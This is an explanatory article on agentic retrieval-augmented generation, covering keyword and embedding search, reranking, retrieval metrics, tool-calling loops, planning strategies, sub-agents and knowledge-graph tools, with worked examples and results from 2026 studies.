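# Agentic retrieval-augmented generation: how a language model chooses and orders its tools at runtime

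## Language models, retrieval and the fixed pipeline

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Software first fetches text from an outside source, such as a company's manuals or the web, and adds it to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from that text. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the method under this name in 2020. In a basic RAG system, programmers fix the steps in advance. The software searches once and passes the results to the model, which writes the answer. In agentic RAG, the model chooses the searches and their order while it works. This takes more time and money, and it remains unsettled whether it produces better-supported answers and whether an outsider can check afterwards how the system arrived at them.

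### Why a language model needs outside text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding program picks one, usually a likely one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Repeating this can produce a whole essay. In training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the probabilities fit a very large body of text. Further training makes the model more likely to give answers that people or automatic checks rate as good.

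The model does not look anything up in this loop. Its factual knowledge is stored in its parameters, which stop changing when training ends. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, reports in its profile *GPT-6 Astra* that the OpenAI model has knowledge up to April 2026. OpenAI released the model in September.

A bigger problem than staleness is that a model can make up facts it hasn't learned well. Suppose someone asks when an obscure college was founded. The training text contains thousands of sentences giving the year some college opened, so the model is likely to produce a sentence of that form whether or not its parameters hold the year for this college. If the year is wrong, the sentence reads exactly as it would if the year were right. Training towards tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one makes the problem worse, because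 it rewards guessing.

The strongest models of late 2026 still guess. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 open-answer questions that models must answer without tools, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out. The firm's "hallucination rate", in the definition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

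The denominator excludes every question the model got right, so the rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than answering partially or admitting it did not know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

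A rate of 59% means that a model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, not to 59% of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a rate of 11% on the remaining 42%, so a little under 5% of all its answers were wrong. Argon answered only 48% correctly but gave wrong answers to about 2%. Someone who can't check the answers might sensibly prefer Argon, even though it answers fewer questions correctly. Guessing has not declined steadily as models improved. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for OpenAI's previous model to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor.

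Models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought. This helps because each written step becomes input for the next. A model multiplying 17 by 24 can write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then add the two, and each step is easier than producing 408 in one go. Developers now train models to do this at length and offer it through "effort" settings, and OpenAI's 59% came at the maximum setting. But the same next-token process writes the steps, and writing more of them cannot recover a founding year that the parameters do not hold.

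Putting the missing fact into the input does help. Everything a model reads and writes in one run has to fit into its context window, a fixed maximum number of tokens. For GPT-6 Astra that is a million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages by the estimate in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. That may be enough to paste in a whole manual without retrieval. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a price of 8 dollars per million input tokens, so filling that model's window once costs 8 dollars before any discount for repeated text. Real collections are far larger than these windows. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) used a fact-checking collection of 5.4 million Wikipedia documents, of which an average of 1.2 were relevant to each query, so a program has to find those one or two.

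### Finding the right passages

Before anyone asks a question, an indexing program converts the source documents to plain text and cuts them into chunks, because a whole document is usually too long to pass to the model and covers too many topics to match a query well. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) recommends chunks of 300 to 500 tokens that overlap by 10 to 15%, so that a sentence at a boundary keeps some of its context. It also recommends keeping headings and dates with each chunk. Without its heading, a chunk that reads "the limit rose to 40" doesn't show which limit rose.

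There are two main ways to match a question to chunks, by words and by meaning. The standard method for words is BM25, a scoring formula from the 1990s. For a query $q$ and a chunk $d$ it adds up one contribution per query word $t$:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f$ is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, $|d|$ is the chunk's length and avgdl is the average chunk length. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is the logarithm of the total number of chunks divided by the number that contain the word, so it is near zero for a word found in almost every chunk and high for a rare name. The fraction limits the effect of repetition and adjusts for chunk length. With $k_1 = 1.5$ and a chunk of average length, it is 1 for one occurrence of a word, 1.43 for two and 2.17 for ten, and it never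 exceeds 2.5, so further repetitions add less and less to the score. With $b = 0.75$, a single occurrence in a chunk twice the average length counts only 0.69, because a longer text is more likely to contain the word by chance.

BM25 takes little compute and matches part numbers, names and error codes very well. It fails when the question and the text use different words, so if someone asks about "getting my money back", it will miss a chunk headed "Refund policy".

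Embeddings address that. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a neural network computes for a piece of text; developers train the network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If we treat each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, similarity becomes the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

$$\text{sim}(\vec q,\vec d)=\frac{\vec q\cdot\vec d}{\lVert\vec q\rVert\,\lVert\vec d\rVert}$$

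The indexing program embeds every chunk once and stores the results. When a question arrives, the system embeds only the question and looks for the nearest chunks, usually with an approximate index that avoids comparing the question against all of them. The weakness of this method is roughly the reverse of BM25's, because two product codes that differ in one digit may have nearly identical embeddings. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore advise running both searches together.

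Both are quick because neither compares the question and chunk closely. Reranking makes that comparison for a short list. A second model, often a cross-encoder, takes the question and one candidate chunk as a single input and outputs a relevance score. It can detect that a chunk mentions the right drug but the wrong dose, which two separately computed embeddings may miss. Because it has to run once per candidate, it is practical for a hundred chunks but not for millions. In the textbook's recipe, the system reranks the top hundred hits and passes six to twelve to the language model.

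### Fixed pipelines, basic and enhanced

The simplest complete system has two parts, a retriever and a language model. The retriever searches with the user's exact question and returns a fixed number of chunks. A program puts the chunks and the question into a prompt, with an instruction to answer from the chunks and cite them, and the model writes the answer. Ferrazzi and colleagues call this naïve RAG. It searches even when the user has only typed "thanks", doesn't reword unclear questions, and gives the model the retrieved chunks without checking that they are relevant.

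Their enhanced pipeline adds a module at each of these weak points. The first module is a router, which decides whether to search at all. Their version stores two sets of example queries, one on the collection's subject and one on other subjects, and classifies a new query by comparing its embedding with both sets.

The rewriter comes next. Questions tend to be short and chunks long, so a similarity search can score a question and a relevant chunk as dissimilar. Ferrazzi and colleagues used HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings), in which a language model writes a short paragraph that answers the question, and the system searches with that paragraph instead. The paragraph may get details wrong, but it only has to resemble the real passage more than the question does. After the search, a reranker sorts the 20 most similar documents before the language model gets them.

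This is still a fixed pipeline, meaning programmers set the steps and their order in advance. The router can skip the search, but no module can start another search based on the results.

### A question that one search cannot answer

In a multi-hop question, the first fact you find tells you what to look up next. For example, to answer "When did the university attended by the author of *Things Fall Apart* open?", you first need to find out that the author, Chinua Achebe, studied at University College, Ibadan. You can then look up when that college opened, which was in 1948.

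Suppose the collection has a million chunks, and one of them reads "The University of Ibadan began in 1948 as a college of the University of London." The only useful word it shares with the question is "university". If that word occurs in 100,000 chunks, its IDF (with natural logarithms) is 2.3, and two occurrences in a chunk of average length give a score of about 3.3. Any chunk of that length that mentions any university twice scores the same. If "things", "fall" and "apart" occur in 80,000, 40,000 and 5,000 chunks respectively, a chunk that contains the novel's title once scores about 11. Reviews, plot summaries and study guides will fill the top of the list, perhaps with Achebe's biography among them, and the Ibadan chunk will be thousands of places down.

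Embedding search has the same problem, since the question is mostly about a novelist and the chunk is about a Nigerian institution. A reranker cannot recover a chunk that is missing from the short list. Even if the chunk were on the list, the reranker would probably score it low against the original question, because the chunk mentions neither Achebe nor his book.

The rewriter has a better chance, because a model asked for a hypothetical answer may well produce "Achebe studied at University College, Ibadan", which gives the search the word it needs. That works because Achebe is famous, but it relies on the model's memory, and retrieval was added because that memory has gaps. It would not help with a question about which site the engineer who approved a certain pump now works at, when the answer is in two internal records. Splitting the question in advance does not solve the problem either,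 because the second half becomes "When did that university open?", without the university's name. Programmers can build a pipeline with two rounds of search, but simple questions need only one round and questions with three hops need three.

### Scoring the search and the answer

Researchers measure such failures with a few standard metrics. One is exact match, which scores the final answer 1 if it equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise, usually after a program converts the text to lowercase and removes punctuation and articles. If the reference is "1948", the correct answer "It opened in 1948" scores 0. Exact match also gives a score of 1 when the model guesses "1948" and the retrieved text contains nothing relevant to the question.

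Recall at $k$ measures the search as the share of all relevant documents that appear among the first $k$ results. If the biography is in the top ten and the Ibadan chunk is not, recall at 10 is 0.5.

Recall ignores order within the top $k$. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, takes order into account. Each result at rank $i$ has a relevance label $\text{rel}_i$, and results lower down count for less:

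$$\text{DCG@}10=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{2^{\text{rel}_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Dividing DCG by the DCG of the best possible ordering gives nDCG at 10, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose both Achebe documents have the label 1 and all others 0, and a search returns the biography first and the Ibadan chunk fourth. The biography contributes $1/\log_2 2 = 1$ and the Ibadan chunk $1/\log_2 5 \approx 0.43$, so DCG is 1.43. The ideal order puts them at ranks 1 and 2, which gives a DCG of $1 + 1/\log_2 3 \approx 1.63$. The nDCG is therefore $1.43/1.63 \approx 0.88$.

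If the Ibadan chunk is missing, the score falls to $1/1.63 \approx 0.61$. The search is then useless for this question, because the results cannot support any answer without the second document, but its score looks only mediocre. Averaging nDCG over thousands of queries hides this difference, which matters when comparing systems on multi-hop questions. Papers often multiply the score by 100, as Ferrazzi and colleagues do.

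### How a tool call works

A language model only produces text. The harness, which is the ordinary code around the model, lets that text start a search, so the system can search a second time with a word from the first results. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a model plus a harness.

The harness first adds a description of each available tool to the context, with its name, what it does and which arguments it takes. A tool here is any program that accepts text arguments and returns text, such as a search engine or a calculator. Developers have trained current models on many examples of requests in a set format, so when a search would be useful, the model is likely to generate something like `{"tool": "search", "query": "Chinua Achebe university"}`. The harness detects the request, stops the generation and checks that the tool exists and the arguments fit. It then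 runs the search itself, appends the results to the context and has the model continue from there. If the request was malformed, the harness appends an error message instead, and the model can try again.

For the Achebe question, the context after the first call contains the words "University College, Ibadan", which were not in the user's question. These words affect the probabilities of every later token, including those in the next request. A search for "University College Ibadan opened" becomes a likely continuation, and it matches the chunk that ranked low in the first search. After that result arrives, the likely continuation is an answer. The loop ends when the model writes an answer without making another request, or when the harness reaches the programmers' limit on the number of calls.

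## What makes retrieval agentic

The loop in the Achebe example ran two searches. A fixed pipeline could do the same if its programmers had written "search, extract a name, search again", but in the loop the model chose the second search. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic RAG solely by whether the model determines the order of the steps at runtime. A system that repeats searches or uses outside tools is not agentic if code fixes their order.

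A model with full control over retrieval makes five decisions: whether to retrieve at all, which tool to call, what query to send, whether the evidence is sufficient, and when to stop. The last two are separate because a model may stop with too little evidence and report that the evidence is insufficient. The model "decides" only in the sense that the tokens it generates determine what happens next. A model in this role is called an orchestrator.

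### The formal model

In *SoK*, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) describe agentic RAG as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps without seeing the whole situation. The document collection is the hidden part, since the model knows only what its searches have returned.

At step $t$ the model has a working memory $M_t$, which starts out as the user's question. It picks an action $a_t$ from the set

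$$\mathcal{A}=\mathcal{A}_{\text{ret}}\cup\mathcal{A}_{\text{reason}}\cup\mathcal{A}_{\text{tool}}\cup\{\text{STOP}\}$$

so it can search, write a piece of reasoning, call some other tool, or stop. The rule that leads from memory to action is the policy, $a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid M_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The symbol $\sim$ means that the system samples the action from a probability distribution, so the same question can lead to different runs. What a tool returns is an observation, and the harness adds it to the memory for the next step. The whole sequence, from question to answer, is a trajectory $\tau$. It can't exceed a maximum number of steps, $T_{\max}$.

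A good policy gives good answers without wasting steps:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(y,y^*)-\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}C(a_t)\right]$$

$R$ scores the answer $y$ against an ideal answer $y^*$, $C$ measures the time, tokens or fees an action uses, and $\lambda$ sets how much $C$ matters. No system can compute this during a real run because $y^*$ is unknown, but it is a target for training and design.

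A run can reach $T_{\max}$ before the model chooses to stop. In *A-RAG* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the program then adds the instruction "Answer the question" and calls the model one last time. The model would otherwise have kept searching, and the user may not be able to tell this from the answer.

### Borderline systems

A router might read a question and pick one of three indexes, such as manuals, contracts or emails. Code then searches that index with the user's exact words. Even if the router is a language model, it makes only one of the five decisions, and it does so before seeing any results.

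Repeated searching can help even when the system searches on a fixed schedule and makes no choices at runtime. In *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested a system that searches after every 16 tokens of the answer and uses those 16 tokens as the query. On two-hop questions, it reached 43.2% exact match, compared with 39.4% for a single search at the start.

Their own method, FLARE, replaces the schedule with a test of the model's draft. The model drafts its next sentence without searching. If every token in the draft has a probability above a threshold, the program keeps the sentence. Otherwise it searches and has the model write the sentence again. If the draft reads "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania" and the university's name has low probabilities, the program can delete the name and search with the rest, so that the likely error doesn't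 affect the search. The probabilities come from the model, but code compares them with the threshold and builds the query. FLARE scored 51.0% on the same questions. Jiang and colleagues also tried giving the model, GPT-3.5, more control by having it write its own search requests, and that variant scored only 42.4%.

In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to generate special tokens within its text. One kind requests retrieval. Others grade whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence just written, and how useful the response is. When the model requests retrieval, code searches with the user's input and the previous sentence. The model then writes one candidate sentence per passage and grades each, and code ranks the candidates by those grades. The model therefore judges the evidence, but if every passage is irrelevant, it can't reword the query or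 try another source before writing the sentence. Programmers can also override the model's choice of whether to retrieve by setting a probability threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, the program searches if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, even when "no" has a higher one.

Corrective RAG (CRAG) is a workflow in which programmers write the branches and a model's judgement selects between them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an evaluator that grades each retrieved document as correct, ambiguous or incorrect. If no document is correct, the program searches the web, and if some are, it removes their irrelevant sentences.

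A deep research agent, a product that searches the web at length and writes a report with citations, clearly uses agentic retrieval. Within the harness's limits, the model writes the queries, follows up on names it finds and ends the search when it has enough information.

Surveys disagree about most of these cases. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use the broadest definition and treat a router as the simplest agentic architecture. Liang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2*, also include routers, Self-RAG and CRAG, but classify them as "predefined reasoning", separate from "agentic reasoning", where the model directs the search. Tang and colleagues class FLARE as a fixed workflow and Self-RAG as an early step towards agentic retrieval. Mishra and colleagues also exclude FLARE. They require a loop with several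 possible steps, although their taxonomy of agentic systems includes a class that retrieves only once.

Du and colleagues have the strictest test for agentic retrieval. The model must choose its own strategy, the number of rounds must vary with the results, and each call must depend on earlier observations. Of the 18 methods they compare, only their own passes. That is partly because of the selection, which leaves out Search-R1, a method that trains a model to search as it reasons and that Tang and colleagues count as agentic. I would give little weight to a claim that "agentic RAG" improves accuracy until it's clear which of these systems the claim covers.

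### A supplier question, step by step

Suppose a purchasing manager at a manufacturer asks in December 2026, "Which of our suppliers belong to firms named in last year's recall notices, and what did we pay them?" The orchestrator has a search engine for recall notices, a graph that records which company owns which, and a database of payments. The table shows one possible run, with invented firms and figures and shortened calls. A thought is the text the model writes before a call, and the thoughts in a run make up its reasoning trace.

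| Step | Thought | Call | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the firms named in the 2025 notices. | search: recall notices, 2025 | Notices 1–10 of 14. They name Norvik Group and Pellam Ltd. |
| 2 | Four notices are missing. | search: same query, page 2 | Notices 11–14. They name Calder Holdings. |
| 3 | Now I can look up what we paid these firms. | database: 2025 payments to Norvik Group, Pellam Ltd, Calder Holdings | 0 rows |
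| 4 | We paid none of them directly, but the question is about suppliers that belong to them. I need their subsidiaries. | graph: companies owned by these three firms | Norvik Group owns Arden Hoses and Fenwick Rubber. Calder Holdings owns Brightcell. Pellam Ltd owns none. |
| 5 | Check payments to those three subsidiaries. | database: 2025 payments to Arden Hoses, Fenwick Rubber, Brightcell | Arden Hoses €240,000; Brightcell €85,500 |
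| 6 | I have the owners and the amounts. | none | The run ends with an answer. |

The answer is that the company paid €240,000 to Arden Hoses, which belongs to Norvik Group, and €85,500 to Brightcell, which belongs to Calder Holdings. The model should also state that the payments are from 2025, because the question doesn't specify a period and the model picked one.

The model made its mistake in step 3, when it skipped the ownership question and searched for the parent firms as if they were the suppliers. The search correctly returned nothing, and a model could easily have stopped there and answered "none". This one recovered because in step 4 it compared the result with the wording of the question.

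We can quantify this with the objective from the formal model. Let a right answer score 1 and a wrong one 0, and subtract 0.02 for each tool call. The run in the table scores $1-5\times0.02=0.90$. Without the mistaken query, it would have scored 0.92. Stopping after step 3 would have given $0-3\times0.02=-0.06$. With these values, stopping too early lowers the score much more than an unnecessary call does.

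### Planning first or one step at a time

In the supplier run, the model chose each step after reading the previous result. This common default follows ReAct, a 2022 method that alternates thoughts and tool calls. Choosing steps this way let the model react to the result "10 of 14". It also means the harness calls the model again after every observation, with a longer context each time.

The model could instead plan every call at the start. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared the two designs. Step-by-step control chooses each action from the question $q$ and the history:

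$$a_t\sim\pi(q,a_1,o_1,\ldots,a_{t-1},o_{t-1})$$

In plan-first control, the model generates the whole sequence of calls from the question alone, $(a_1,\ldots,a_T)\sim\pi(q)$. The plan uses placeholders for results that don't exist yet, so a later call can refer to "the output of step 1". If a call fails, the model gets the history up to that point and writes a new plan.

Otani and colleagues ran four models on about 3,000 questions over knowledge bases and Wikipedia. They found no statistical evidence that step-by-step control was more accurate than planning first, and step-by-step control used two to three times as many tokens. Earlier studies had found plan-first systems brittle, but many of them gave the system no way to replan.

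I find this convincing for questions where a bad step produces a visible failure, but less so for the supplier question. A plan that went from notices to owners to payments would have avoided the wrong turn. But the first search returned ten valid notices, so nothing would have triggered a new plan, and the system would have continued without Calder Holdings. The answer would have omitted Brightcell and its €85,500, with no error message. Otani and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step control may still be better for exploratory tasks.

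A middle approach is to plan the sub-questions first and write the queries later. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *Plan Before Search*. They wanted to prevent drift, in which a partly relevant document shapes the next query, which finds more such documents, until the search no longer addresses the original question. Across 12 model settings, their method scored an average of 5.3 exact-match points higher on multi-hop questions than a similar method without a plan. Planning may not account for all of that gain, because the planning models also trained on 4,500 example runs, and the comparison method failed to train in one setting. When the researchers removed only the reward for following the plan, scores fell by 1.7 points in one model and 2.5 in another.

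A plan also shows which calls can run in parallel. Otani and colleagues give the example "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?" This takes four calls: look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent, and compare. The Google lookup doesn't depend on the Instagram ones, so the longest chain is three calls. If every call takes two seconds, running the Google lookup in parallel cuts the total from eight seconds to six. Parallel calls help less with the supplier question, because the graph query needs the firms' names and the payment query needs the subsidiaries.

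### Delegating to sub-agents

In the supplier run, the text of 14 recall notices stays in the context to the end, although only three names matter. An orchestrator can avoid this by delegating the question "Which firms do the 2025 recall notices name?" to a sub-agent, a separate model run with a fresh context, which returns a short report. But the orchestrator sees only that report. If the sub-agent reads ten notices and doesn't mention the other four, the orchestrator doesn't get the "10 of 14" count that would show some are missing.

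In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) asked whether delegating or searching needs the larger model. In their system, a delegating model breaks the question into sub-questions over at most four rounds. Each sub-question goes to a sub-agent that has up to three turns to search, read and report. A third model, kept the same throughout, writes the final answer from the question, the sub-questions and the reports. It isn't given the retrieved passages or the other models' reasoning, so differences in the score should come from delegating or searching.

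The test used 3,869 questions from five datasets. Splitting the roles beat a single agent by 4.5 to 8.6 points of exact match across six model sizes. For the smaller models, this comparison slightly favors the split system, because its answers were written by Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, while the single agent wrote its own. In the fairest comparison, Qwen3-32B filled every role in both systems, and splitting the roles raised exact match from 31.4% to 36.9%.

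They then varied the size of the model in one role at a time. The small model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 1.7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is roughly 167 times larger.

| Delegating model | Searching model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-1.7B, trained for the role | 41.8% |

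A larger delegating model added 11.3 points, and a larger searching model then added only 2.6. Cai and colleagues conclude that breaking up the question is the bottleneck. They didn't test a small delegating model with a large searching model, so better searching might help more when the delegation is weak. The questions were also all in English, and the searches used a fixed collection of Wikipedia text. Still, if only one model can be large, it seems sensible to make it the delegating one.

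The last row of the table shows that the small searching model had yet to learn when its evidence was insufficient, which is one of the five decisions. It could already search and read well enough, but before the extra training it ran a second search in only 11 of 6,348 sub-tasks. A stronger model in the same role did so in 40% of them. Cai and colleagues trained the small model partly on runs where one search had failed and a second had succeeded. It then matched the large model while using 37% fewer tokens.

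Delegation also creates an error that is hard to spot. One question was who the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton, was. The large delegating model generated a sub-question about his father, then one about his father's mother, and got the right answer. The small one began with a sub-question about Hugh's own mother. The sub-agent correctly reported Anne Livingstone, the next sub-question was about her parents, and the system returned the wrong woman. Checking each report against its source would not reveal the mistake, because the reports were accurate and the sub-questions were wrong.

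## Search, graph and symbolic tools

The supplier run used a search engine, an ownership graph and a payments database. A search can miss a document, a graph can lack a connection, and a badly written database query can return a believable but wrong number. The orchestrator receives all of these results as text, and wrong results often look the same as correct ones.

| Tool | Takes | Returns | Exact for | Where errors enter |
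|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Words | Ranked chunks | Whether a term occurs in the indexed text | Different wording, faulty conversion of scans and PDFs |
| Embedding search | A phrase or question | The nearest chunks | Nothing | Similar but irrelevant text |
| Web search | A query | Titles, addresses and short extracts | Nothing | Unreliable pages, unknown ranking rules |
| Graph query | A starting point and types of relation | Entities and paths | Connections among the recorded relations | Wrong starting entity, missing relations |
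| Database query | A query in a formal language | Rows | Filters, counts and totals over the recorded rows | Translation from the question, unwritten business rules |
| Calculator or code | An expression or program | Its output | Arithmetic and other defined procedures | Wrong formula or inputs |
| Logic solver | Facts, rules and a claim | Whether the claim follows | Deduction from those rules | Translation from ordinary language |

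### Searching a collection and reading inside it

An embedding search normally returns the nearest chunks, however far away they are. If someone asks about a product the company never made, the tool still returns ten chunks, all about other products. A keyword search can come back empty. If a part number gets no hits, the model can conclude that it does not occur in the indexed text with that spelling. Neither tool suits a question such as "How many of our contracts lack a termination clause?", because both return at most a fixed number of chunks and the relevant contracts are the ones without the words in the query.

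Web search usually takes two tools. One returns a list of pages with short extracts, and the other fetches a page the model picks from the list. An outside company controls the index and the ranking, so the same query may return different pages next week. Researchers who want repeatable tests therefore often replace the web with a fixed collection of pages. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) compared the live web with a fixed collection on 380 questions that each need both a search and a database query. In one of two agent designs, the same model had an average success rate of 32.8% on the live web and 32.4% on the fixed collection. The questions came from Wikipedia and an existing web crawl, so this result may not hold for questions about recent news.

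Long documents are hard to use even when the search finds the right one. A table in a 300-page report may continue on the next page, away from its column headings. Agentic Search, which the French AI company Mistral released in August 2026, gives the model tools for moving through a document. Mistral's *Introducing Agentic Search* lists five: `search` queries the existing index, `open` opens a document, `navigate` goes to a page or section, `read` returns the text there, and `grep` searches the open document for a text pattern.

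In an example from Mistral, the task is to find total US national defense spending over the calendar months of 1953. The source is a series of Treasury bulletins that report by fiscal year, so each of the first ten hits covers only part of 1953. A system limited to one search found figures for January to June and could not answer. With Agentic Search, the model ran a second search with the words "November December 1954 to date", which brought up the February 1954 bulletin. It then read page 15, where one table gives all twelve months, and answered 44,463 million dollars.

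That sum is correct. The run includes no calculator call, so the model apparently added the twelve numbers itself. The run is also better evidence for searching twice than for navigation, since the second search had already found the right page.

In Mistral's own tests, Agentic Search raised the share of correct answers from 26.7% to 86% on FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial filings, and from 6.3% to 51.9% on OfficeQA Pro, which has many questions about tables in several documents. If the baseline was a single search, as in the example, these gains reflect both navigation and repeated searching. Mistral also reports up to 39.6% lower latency at the 90th percentile, the time within which 90% of requests finish, and up to a third fewer tokens. It attributes the token savings to fewer repeated searches, so the baseline for that comparison must have already searched more than once.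 This makes the comparison more informative for anyone considering adding navigation tools to an existing agent.

### Graphs of entities and relations

A knowledge graph stores facts as nodes and edges. A node stands for an entity, such as a company, and an edge for a relation between two entities, such as "owns". A graph query describes a pattern of nodes and edges, and the database returns every match. If the graph in the supplier example also held the recall notices, one query in the language Cypher could find all the subsidiaries:

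```
MATCH (n:Notice {year: 2025})-[:NAMES]->(p:Company)-[:OWNS]->(s:Company)
RETURN p.name, s.name
```

The query starts at each notice from 2025, follows a NAMES edge to a company, and then follows an OWNS edge to a subsidiary. It has no ten-result limit, so it would not cut off the last four notices as the search did. It covers only one level of ownership, so to include subsidiaries of subsidiaries, the model would have to write `[:OWNS*1..3]`, which follows up to three OWNS edges in a row.

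A graph query returns exactly what the graph's edges record, but it has to start from the right node. A user who types "Norvik" may mean Norvik Group, while the graph also contains an unrelated company called Norvik Shipping. If the matching program picks the shipping company, the query returns that company's subsidiaries instead. Many users describe the thing they want instead of naming it.

Missing edges are harder to notice. In the supplier run, the graph returned no subsidiaries for Pellam Ltd. Pellam may have no subsidiaries, or the graph may be missing them. The tool's output is the same in both cases, so writing "Pellam Ltd owns none" in the final answer would claim more than the graph supports.

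People build some graphs by hand or from official registers, which is slow and limits the graph to relations that somebody decided to record. Alternatively, a model can read every chunk and write the relations it finds as triples, such as (Norvik Group, owns, Arden Hoses). A program then merges different names for the same entity. This takes less human work and covers whatever the documents mention, but the model might turn a sentence about Norvik selling Arden Hoses into an "owns" edge. A bad merge is worse because if the program treats two firms called Calder as one, every path through that node may connect unrelated companies.

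GraphRAG is RAG that retrieves from such a graph, usually together with ordinary text search. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the graph is worth having, using a medical collection with about 129,000 entities, including genes, drugs and diseases, and 8.1 million relations between them. Every design used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. The model wrote an answer and listed the matching entities in order of relevance. The score below, Hit@1, is the share of questions for which the first entity listed was correct.

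| Scenario | Design | Hit@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One search of entity descriptions | 61.5% |
| 2 | One search of descriptions that also list each entity's direct relations | 69.7% |
| 3 | Curated graph alone | 13.8% |
| 4 | One search plus a graph extracted from the descriptions | 56.0% |
| 5 | One search plus the curated graph | 64.2% |
| 6 | Fixed pipeline that rewrites the question, searches and reranks | 62.4% |
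| 7 | Agent with the three modules of scenario 6 as tools | 65.1% |
| 8 | Agent with the search tool only | 68.8% |
| 9 | Agent with the search tool and the curated graph | 60.6% |

These percentages are all multiples of 1/109, which implies a test of 109 questions. With that many questions, each score has a standard error of about 4.5 points, except the very low one in scenario 3, so most of the differences between scores in the table could be partly due to chance.

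The graph alone failed by too much for that to explain it. In scenario 3, a model picked out the names in the question, and a program collected up to 100 paths of at most two edges from each matching node. A typical question asks for a gene that is "involved in vesicle transport" and "located in the kinetochore", without naming the gene. A node for a common process may also have far more than 100 paths around it, so the program would drop some, possibly including the one with the answer.

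Comparing scenarios 4 and 5 suggests that curation matters. The extracted graph in scenario 4 did even worse than searching the descriptions with no graph. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the graph's poor quality, but scenario 4 also used a different, ready-made retrieval system, which may explain part of the difference.

Scenarios 7 to 9 vary the agent's tools. When the agent could choose how to use the modules of the fixed pipeline, it got three more questions right. Removing its rewriting and reranking tools, and telling it to do that work itself, added another four correct answers. Adding the graph tool then reduced the total by nine. The graph tool retrieved a few correct entities that search had missed, but Chen and colleagues found that the additional text pushed correct answers further down the agent's final list. Adding the tool also nearly doubled the tokens used per question,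 from 237,000 to 466,000.

Part of the problem was the format of the graph results. The tool repeated both entity names for every relation, and overlapping results accumulated in the context with each call. When the researchers grouped relations, removed duplicates and allowed more paths, the score in scenario 9 rose to 64.2% with 272,000 tokens. That is still below search alone, but with only 109 questions, the remaining gap doesn't prove that the graph hurt performance.

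In a related test with scenario 5, the model's answers left out many correct entities that were in the prompt. With the largest graph results, the prompt contained 83.5% of the correct entities, but the answers included only 47.9%. The model named 85.5% of the correct entities that appeared in the first tenth of the prompt, but only 26.3% of those between 30% and 40% of the way through. Some of this decline may reflect relevance, since the best search results came first. The wording of the question also affected the answers. When a question asked "What is an investigational" drug of a certain kind, the model named one drug, although the prompt contained all 14 that counted as correct.

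Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent with minimal tools "achieves superior results across the board", but their table doesn't support this. Scenario 2, which used a single search and no agent, got one more question right than the agent in scenario 8. All scenario 2 added to scenario 1 was a list of each entity's direct relations at the end of the entity's description, where an ordinary text search could find them. They did not try the most interesting combination, an agent with these richer descriptions.

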